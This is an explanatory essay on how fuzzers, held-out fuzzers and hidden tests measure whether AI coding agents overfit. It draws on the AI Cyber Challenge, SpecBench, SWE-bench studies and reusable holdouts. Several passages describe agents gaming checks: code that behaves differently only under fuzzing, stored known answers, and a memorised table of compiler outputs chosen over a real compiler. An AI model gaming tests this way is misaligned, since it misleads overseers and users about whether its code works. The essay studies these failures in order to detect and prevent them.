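Fuzzers that share an oracle all miss the faults it can't detect, whatever inputs they generate. One fault in the AI Cyber Challenge was an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d. An ordinary fuzzer could find it, but only with a sanitizer for undefined behaviour, because the usual sanitizer detects only memory errors. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, only one of the seven finalists handled this correctly. *AutoFuzz* addresses the problem by treating each pairing of a fuzzer and a sanitizer as a separate choice, which performed better than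 giving each method equal turns.

One fault can also hide others. In the Java library pdfbox, a single harness exposed six faults that caused timeouts or exhausted memory. The fuzzer kept hitting one of the timeouts and could not reach two of the other faults. This should be less of a problem in a repair loop, because the fuzzer can get past the first fault once the agent fixes it.

The competition's results also suggest adding a fuzzer that uses a language model to read the code and write inputs. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, sharing inputs between them, on the 63 faults planted in the final. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 faults in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists' systems found 22 faults that these fuzzers missed, largely because language models could read the code and write suitable inputs. Some of those inputs had to survive decompression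 or a change of text encoding before reaching the fault, and randomly altered inputs rarely do. However, 15 of the 22 faults were in challenges that told the systems which code had recently changed, so the advantage would probably be smaller on a whole program.

### Swarm testing

A tester can also get variety from a single generator. In *Swarm Testing* (2012), Groce, Zhang and colleagues randomly leave some features out of each test, whereas the usual practice had been to let every test use every feature. A feature might be a type of function call, or a construct such as pointers in a generated C program.

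But some features prevent others from causing a failure. For example, a stack is a data structure in which a push adds an item and a pop removes the latest one. Suppose a stack fails when it holds 20 items. A test that makes 20 calls, choosing push or pop at random each time, exposes the fault only if all 20 are pushes, which happens about once in a million tests. If the tester instead tosses a coin before each test to decide whether to allow each feature, a quarter of the tests will allow pushes and forbid pops, and all of those will expose the fault.

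Leaving out some features also makes room for more calls to the others. If a test has room for 100 calls and there are 20 features, it uses each about five times. If it leaves out half of the features, it uses each remaining one about ten times, so it is more likely to trigger a fault that needs many calls of one type.

Groce and colleagues tested a collection of C compilers using Csmith with randomised settings. In a week, they found 42% more distinct ways to crash the compilers than with Csmith's default settings, which its developers had tuned heavily by hand. YARPGen also randomises its own settings for each program it generates.

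Swarm testing makes a generator's inputs vary much more, so it helps defend against an agent that tunes its code to the typical ones, and it takes little effort. But it can't supply a feature that the generator lacks, so no selection of Csmith's features would test floating-point arithmetic. It also makes some combinations rarer. If a fault needs five particular features and each has a 50% chance of inclusion, only one test in 32 can trigger it. The SQL databases in Zhao and colleagues' study failed when queries combined features, so a tester should also run some tests with every feature switched on.

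### Rewarding the average or the worst result

An agent in a repair loop can keep working until every fuzzer stops finding failures. In reinforcement learning, the trainer also has to score code that still fails sometimes, so it must combine the results from several fuzzers into one score. The obvious choices are the average failure rate across the fuzzers and the highest rate from any one of them. There seems to be no published experiment that compares these two choices for fuzzers, so what follows is reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

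Suppose one program fails on 30% of one fuzzer's inputs and never on those of two others, while a second program fails on 12% of the inputs from each. The average failure rate is 10% for the first program and 12% for the second, so a reward based on the average favours the first program despite its serious weakness on one fuzzer. A reward based on the worst result favours the second program, because its highest failure rate is 12% and the first program's is 30%.

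If the score is the average across fuzzers, a model can do well by handling two similar fuzzers perfectly and neglecting the third. Adding another fuzzer of the same family makes this worse because it gives that family more weight. Adding a duplicate does not change the worst result across fuzzers, except by chance.

But chance affects the worst result more than the average. Suppose a program's true failure rate is 10% under each of three fuzzers, and the trainer runs 100 inputs from each. The measured rate for one fuzzer will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. The average of the three is typically off by only 1.7 points, because the errors partly cancel. The highest of the three varies by about 2.2 points and is also too high, at 12.5% on average, because it always comes from the fuzzer whose inputs happened to cause the most failures. Running more inputs reduces both the variation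 and the overestimate.

Rewarding the model on the worst result also gives it less to learn from. If the code fails on 30% of one fuzzer's inputs, the model gets no credit for reducing the failure rate on another's from 20% to 5%. A single bad oracle can limit the reward too. If one fuzzer's oracle wrongly reports a failure on 10% of inputs, the worst result can't fall below about 10%, so the model gains nothing by reducing the failure rate on the other fuzzers below that level.

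A reasonable compromise would be to combine the two, after subtracting failures that a correct reference program also produces. The closest published example is the security reward used by Le and colleagues, which was zero if any attack script succeeded. This reward in effect used the worst result, but all the scripts came from one system, so it did not test different fuzzers.

### Training the tester and the coder together

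A fixed set of fuzzers gives a model a fixed target during training. An alternative is to train a second model to write tests, so that the tests change as the code improves. Two systems from 2025 do this with unit tests for short programming problems.

UTRL, described in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains two models against each other. It rewards the test-writing model for exposing faults in the other model's solutions, and the code-writing model for passing the tests. After this training, a four-billion-parameter model wrote better tests than both GPT-4.1 and the same model trained to imitate tests written by people.

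*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces CURE, which trains one model to write both code and unit tests. CURE rewards the model for code that passes trusted tests supplied with each problem, and for tests that distinguish correct solutions from faulty ones. The training improved the accuracy of the model's code by 5.3%. When the model generated several solutions and used its own tests to choose one, accuracy improved by 9.0%.

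These results suggest that a tester can learn from a coder's mistakes, but they don't show that the resulting code is less overfitted to its tests than code trained against a good fuzzer.

The tester may also settle on a narrow kind of test. Suppose 80% of the coder's programs fail on an empty list and 10% fail on a list with repeated values. A tester that earns a reward for each program it breaks will mostly write tests with empty lists. Once the coder handles these, the tester has to move on to repeated values and may stop testing empty lists. The coder can then forget how to handle empty lists without losing any reward, and the two models may repeat the cycle.

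UTRL's design is more exposed to this than CURE's, because its coder is rewarded on the generated tests. CURE's coder is rewarded on trusted tests that stay fixed, though it can still overfit to them. The trainer can reduce the risk by keeping old tests and by giving the tester extra reward for exposing failures that no earlier test caught. Running an ordinary fuzzer alongside the tester would also help, since its inputs don't depend on the coder's current mistakes.

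*P2Patch* kept its old attacks as tests in this way, but it didn't train either agent. Its final patches still failed to block some of the separately written exploits. Both agents used the same model, which may have limited the variety of the attacks.

### When one model writes both the code and the inputs

If a model misunderstands a task, it may make the same mistake in the code and in the tests. Suppose a specification allows values "from 1 up to and including n", and the model overlooks "including". Its code mishandles n, and its input generator stops at n − 1. The fuzzer can then run for hours without finding the fault. Adding more input generators written by the same model may not help, because they may all stop at n − 1.

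Valentin and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how often a model repeats its mistakes. They asked each of 16 language models to write several programs for the same task, ran the programs on the same inputs, and looked for disagreements. If the task has only one correct answer, at least one of two programs that disagree must be wrong. The probability that two programs disagree is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities of being wrong, which is twice the model's error rate.

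Such disagreements revealed errors in 69% of the tasks with faulty programs on one benchmark and 66% on another. In the remaining third or so, the programs agreed even though the model had made errors, which suggests that they were wrong in the same way. Generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points, so more samples from one model are evidently a poor substitute for an independent source.

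The study did not have a model write fuzzing inputs for its own code, so it doesn't measure the bias directly. Its results still give reason to doubt that a second attempt by the same model is an independent check. A different model should help, although two models trained on similar data may also share some misunderstandings.

A conventional fuzzer avoids part of the problem because random changes to bytes don't depend on how a model reads the specification. But the model can reintroduce its misunderstanding if it writes the harness. If the harness accepts only values below n, every fuzzer that uses it will miss the fault. It is therefore safer for a person, or at least a different model, to write the harness and the input limits from the specification, without seeing the code.

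## What can a held-out fuzzer show, and how long does it stay held out?

When every fuzzer in a repair loop misses the same fault, running them longer won't reveal it. The tester needs a held-out fuzzer, one that played no part in the loop. It can show whether the agent's repairs help on inputs the agent never worked against, but it becomes less independent each time its results influence the code.

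### A protocol for a held-out test

The tester should settle the comparison before the agent starts work:

1. Choose a held-out fuzzer that builds its inputs differently from the development fuzzer and has its own harness and seeds. Keep it where the agent can't read it.
2. Freeze the first working version of the program and run both fuzzers on it.
3. Run a trusted reference program on the same inputs, and discard any input that the reference program fails.
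4. Let the agent repair the program using only the development fuzzer.
5. Freeze the finished program, run both fuzzers on it with fresh inputs, and screen those inputs with the reference program too.
6. Report all four failure rates with their margins of error, and say how often anyone has already used the held-out fuzzer's results.

The margins matter because a small sample can make a useless repair look good. If n independent inputs give a failure rate of p, the 95% margin is roughly ±2 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the record parser fails on 300 of 400 held-out records before the repairs and on 200 of 400 afterwards. The rates are 75% and 50%, with margins of about 4 and 5 percentage points, so the improvement is real. If it failed on 15 of 20 records before and 10 of 20 after, the rates would be the same but the margins would be about 20 points, and chance could explain the difference. If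 there are no failures, the rule of three gives the upper limit on the failure rate.

The tester should also run each input more than once. Zhang, Park and colleagues describe a fault in the AI Cyber Challenge that crashed the program only on the second execution of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid finding.

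Most new software has no reference program, so a person has to inspect a sample of the held-out failures and decide which ones a correct program would avoid.

If the development failure rate falls and the held-out rate doesn't, the code has probably overfitted, but a proper repair can also produce this result. Suppose the agent properly repairs a fault in a compression option that the development fuzzer uses but the held-out fuzzer never sets. The held-out rate will not change, because the held-out fuzzer never runs the repaired code. The tester can check for this by recording the held-out fuzzer's coverage. If the held-out fuzzer does run the repaired code and still triggers the same fault, the repair was too narrow.

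Regehr's test of repaired compiler code with Csmith followed much of this protocol, but it covered only one program. Measuring how often agents overfit would require many programs and several attempts at each.

### Cross-team scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge used held-out inputs on a larger scale. In its semifinal, each team's patch had to stop a crashing input that the same team had found. For the final in August 2025, under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers collected crashing inputs from all the teams, added their own, and grouped them by the fault they triggered. A patch counted as fixing a fault only if it stopped every input in the group.

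The organisers did this scoring after each task's deadline, so the other teams' inputs stayed held out and no system could adapt its patches to them. The functional tests served as development tests, because a system could learn during the task whether a patch had passed them and then submit a better one.

The check was more demanding when more teams had found the fault. In an example from DARPA, one fault has five crashing inputs, from three teams and the organisers. Another has a single input from one team, so a patch by that team would be tested only against the input it was written to stop. A large number of inputs doesn't guarantee variety. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single fault.

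All the inputs also ran through the organisers' harnesses under libFuzzer. This check could expose a patch that fitted one team's input too closely, but not faults that those harnesses never reached.

Some patches did prevent crashes on inputs that the systems writing them had never seen. In shadowsocks-libev, a network tool, the same mistake caused five buffer overflows at different places in one function. Three systems fixed overflows for which they had no crashing input. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, some systems recognised the pattern and repaired every instance together.

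The organisers penalised inaccurate submissions, so the results include accuracy figures for each system. The numbers of accurate patches below follow from the published percentages:

| System | Patches counted | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% |
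| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

Of the 202 patches, 103 were inaccurate, but nobody has published how many of them failed because of another team's input. A patch could also count as inaccurate because it didn't compile, stopped no crash, or was redundant. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain account for 89 of the 103, and Zhang, Park and colleagues trace most of those to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two tasks. The other five systems had 14 inaccurate patches between them, so under the scoring rules at most 14 of their patches could have failed because of another team's input.

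The same study includes a separate test of how well automatic checks work. Two simpler agents, Claude Code and a minimal patching agent called MultiRetrieval, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to try to patch the competition's 63 faults. Two reviewers then examined the patches that compiled, stopped the known crashing input and passed the functional tests. The share of wrong patches was 37.7% for Claude Code (20 of 53) and 45.6% for MultiRetrieval (26 of 57). Others have quoted the share as 16% to 38%, possibly because they confused one of the agents with Atlantis, which had 16.2% inaccurate patches in the competition.

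The totals of 53 and 57 appear to count faults, not individual patches. Each agent had three runs and got credit for a fault if any run produced a correct patch, so a single run would probably have fixed fewer faults.

More crashing inputs would have caught some of these errors. In the web server library mongoose, the agents patched the source files named in the crash report but missed a combined copy of the code that the build used. Crash tests would have missed other errors, however many were run. One patch to the image library libavif stopped an overflow but produced the wrong colours along the edges of images. *PatchBench* found both problems in patches by newer agents.

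### SpecBench: the nearest controlled measurement

No published study runs the full protocol on many agent-written programs. The nearest is *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues, May 2026), which uses fixed tests instead of fuzzers. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. On average, the agent can see 59 tests per task, each covering one feature, and the researchers score its program on 93 hidden tests, most of which combine features.

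In about 2,000 runs with three coding tools, the agents nearly always reached almost perfect scores on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were often far lower. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the procedure that chose which version to develop further.

Zhao and colleagues report that the gap grew with task size, by 27 points (28 in their abstract) for each tenfold increase in lines of code. This figure describes the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, though it is often read as the typical gap. The trend is plausible because a larger program has many more ways for its parts to interact, but size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it can't predict the gap for a particular program.

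More work by the agent didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew. The 2,900-line table of memorised compiler outputs, which the search procedure selected over a real compiler, shows how this can happen.

The main objection is that the hidden tests, which combine features, may be harder than the visible ones. If so, an agent could score much lower on the hidden tests without having fitted its code to the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues answer that the specification requires every combination they test and that their reference programs pass all the tests, but the hidden tests could still be harder for imperfect code.

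In a further, more informative experiment, Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set and kept the hidden set unchanged. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could handle combinations once they had tests for them. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points. On several others it barely changed, and Zhao and colleagues partly concede the objection by taking this as a sign that those combinations are hard to implement.

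Even the SQL result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task has only 11 hidden tests and 9 points is about one test. The gap between visible and hidden scores can also shrink because harder visible tests lower the visible score, even if the hidden score doesn't improve.

An appendix to *SpecBench* presents an earlier study by the same researchers, with an experiment less open to this objection. Agents improved programs for ten scheduling, packing and similar problems, using scores from a limited set of problem instances. The researchers then scored the programs on the full hidden set. In 46.8% of cases, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The hidden tests were mainly more instances of the same problems, so extra difficulty is a less likely explanation. Some of these cases could still be chance, because the study counted any visible gain, however small, that came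 without a hidden gain.

### Patches for SWE-bench issues

Ahmed and colleagues studied what happens when a model changes its code to satisfy a test, using 449 reported problems in Python projects from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. For each problem, one system wrote a patch and another, using the same language model, wrote a test from the problem report. The researchers then ran the project developers' own tests, which neither system had seen.

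With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, the figure was 33%. Nobody had yet revised the patches to pass the generated tests, so these percentages mainly measure how weak the tests were.

In the next step, Claude received feedback on the 220 problems where its patch had failed the generated test, and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. After revision, 22 more patches passed, but 14 of them (64%) failed the developers' tests. Among all patches that passed the generated tests, the share that failed the developers' tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5%.

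Eight of the 22 revised patches were correct. But one had already been correct before the revision, and the revisions broke two other patches that had worked, so the loop solved a net total of only five more problems. When given the developers' tests instead, the model solved 14 more. Even then, 13 of the 223 patches that passed these tests broke something else. Both models are old, and a newer model might gain more from the same loop.

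### Why detecting cheating is a different task

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EVILGENIE* seems less favourable to held-out tests. It compares several ways of detecting agents that cheat on programming problems. A language model that read the agent's work was very effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

This doesn't mean that held-out tests are of little use, because finding cheats and measuring correctness require different evidence. The versions of the record parser illustrate the difference:

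- The parser with the 16-bit counter contains an ordinary mistake. A judge looking for cheating should clear it, but it fails on half of the held-out fuzzer's records.
- The parser that rejects long records only during fuzzing passes both fuzzers. A judge reading the code could notice the suspicious condition straight away.
- The parser that stores 200 known answers fails on new inputs and also looks wrong to a reader, so either method would catch it.

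A held-out failure is therefore weak evidence of cheating, since programs without deliberate exploits fail too. Such exploits were rare in *SpecBench*, so a judge that looked only for them would have passed most of the faulty programs there. The held-out failure rate matters more for studying overfitting to a fuzzer, and a code review can then help explain it.

### How a held-out fuzzer is used up

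A fuzzer stops being held out as soon as its findings influence the code. This happens when the agent is given a failing input and asked for a repair. It also happens when a developer reads the held-out results and tells the agent to "check how it handles long records", because the agent then has the useful part of the finding even though it hasn't seen the input.

A held-out fuzzer also stops being held out when a developer uses it to choose between finished programs. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a parser, all of which pass the development fuzzer. Each version has a 50% chance of containing a fault that only fuzzer A can find, and an independent 50% chance of containing one that only fuzzer B can find. Before any selection, fuzzer A finds faults in about half the versions, which shows that this agent's code often fails outside the development fuzzer's range. The developer then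 keeps a version that passes fuzzer A. That version still has a 50% chance of failing under fuzzer B, but its result on fuzzer A no longer indicates this risk.

The clean result from fuzzer A is true, because the chosen program handles those inputs. If the tester draws fresh inputs after choosing the program, the result also gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate under fuzzer A. But the tester can no longer treat fuzzer A as an example of an unfamiliar fuzzer.

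Code can therefore overfit both a stored sample of inputs and the fuzzer's input distribution. Fresh random inputs can replace the sample, but they don't help once the code fits the kinds of input the fuzzer tends to produce.

Once an agent uses a fuzzer's results to repair a program, the fuzzer is no longer held out for that program. It is still held out for the next program if the agent keeps no memory of the work. But if a company uses the fuzzer's score to train the model, the fuzzer is no longer held out for anything the model later writes.

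### What reusable holdouts can protect

Statisticians have studied in detail how stored samples become less reliable with reuse. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues considered an analyst who keeps consulting the same held-out data and changes the analysis in response. In their example, the labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. After the analyst repeatedly used an ordinary held-out set to choose features, the classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate on that set.

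Their method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. Applied to fuzzing, it would handle each new version of the code as follows:

1. It calculates the failure rates on the development inputs and on the held-out inputs.
2. If the two are close, it reports only the development rate, so the agent learns almost nothing about the held-out inputs.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out rate with a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
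4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise prevents the agent from learning about individual inputs. Without it, an agent could change how its code handles one record and see from the score whether that record was in the held-out sample. The method also adds noise to the threshold for the same reason.

With this protection, a moderate sample can support very many questions. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the number of times the method reveals a gap. Agents that rarely overfit to the stored inputs can therefore use the same sample for a long time.

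Three things limit its value for fuzzing. The guarantee covers only the distribution the held-out inputs came from, so it doesn't help if the code has overfitted to the fuzzer as a whole. If the development and held-out fuzzers are very different, their failure rates may differ for almost every version of the code, which would quickly use up the budget. The noise would also hide small failure rates, since a method accurate to one percentage point can't distinguish 0.5% from 0.0015%.

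A fuzzer that can produce thousands of new inputs an hour rarely needs Thresholdout. The method is more useful where each test takes a lot of work to produce, as with attacks written by hand, and where failure rates are still high.

### Reporting only a score

A simpler precaution is to tell the agent its score and nothing else. How much this protects a stored sample depends on how detailed the score is. Suppose an agent submits up to ten versions of its code, and the tester runs each on the same 500 stored inputs, stopping at the first version that passes them all. The selection bound then gives these limits on that version's failure rate, with 95% confidence:

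| What the agent learns after each failed version | Limit on the final failure rate |
|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 1.1% |
| The failure count, rounded into one of ten bands | 4.7% |
| The exact number of failures | 12% |
| One failing input | 13% |

The limits differ because more detailed answers could lead the agent to many more programs. If every answer is just "failed", the agent can produce only ten versions, whatever the stored inputs are. An exact count has 500 possible values, so nine counts could lead to about 500⁹ different final versions. The limits allow for an agent that extracts all the information it can, and an ordinary agent would probably overfit less. Still, in the worst case, giving an exact score is not much safer than revealing a failing input.

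In the SWE-bench study, Ahmed and colleagues tested this kind of restriction by hiding the generated tests and telling the model only whether its patch had passed. Among the patches that then started passing these tests, the share that failed the developers' tests fell from 64% to 57% with Claude but rose from 59% to 69% with GPT-4o. Each figure is based on 14 to 22 patches, so the changes could be due to chance, but hiding the tests clearly didn't solve the problem. It stops a model from copying the expected answer, but a weak test still accepts wrong patches. Both models also produced fewer correct patches.

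If the held-out fuzzer finds a serious vulnerability, the developers have to fix it, even though the fuzzer then becomes a development fuzzer for that program.

### Rotating fuzzers and keeping them secret

With rotation, the held-out fuzzer joins the development loop after each release so that the agent can repair everything the fuzzer finds, and a new fuzzer takes its place. The AI Cyber Challenge did something similar with its tasks. DARPA gave teams data from three practice rounds so that they could improve their systems, but did not disclose the projects in the final beforehand.

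Rotating held-out fuzzers requires several that really differ, and these are hard to find. C compilers have several, but a new file format may have none, and an old fuzzer with a few changed settings may still miss the same kinds of input. A language model can write new generators with little effort, though it should be a different model from the one that wrote the code. Rotation also makes releases harder to compare, since a rise in the held-out failure rate may only mean that the new fuzzer is better at triggering failures. Running the old and new fuzzers on the same release would show how much of the rise is due to the change of fuzzer.

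Keeping the generator secret also protects against leaks through training data. A model may have read the source code of a well-known fuzzer such as Csmith, along with years of bug reports about what it finds. But outsiders can't check whether a secret generator's tests are valid and cover the important kinds of input. Publishing each generator once it is no longer held out would let them check past results without weakening the next test.

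Rotation seems the best default for most projects because it turns used-up fuzzers into better development tests. Reporting only a verdict is worth adding when the tester has to reuse stored inputs, and secrecy is worthwhile mainly when many developers use the same model or compete on the same test. Before an important release, developers should also have one fuzzer that they have never run on the program. If it finds a fault and they repair it, they will need another unused fuzzer to test the repaired version.
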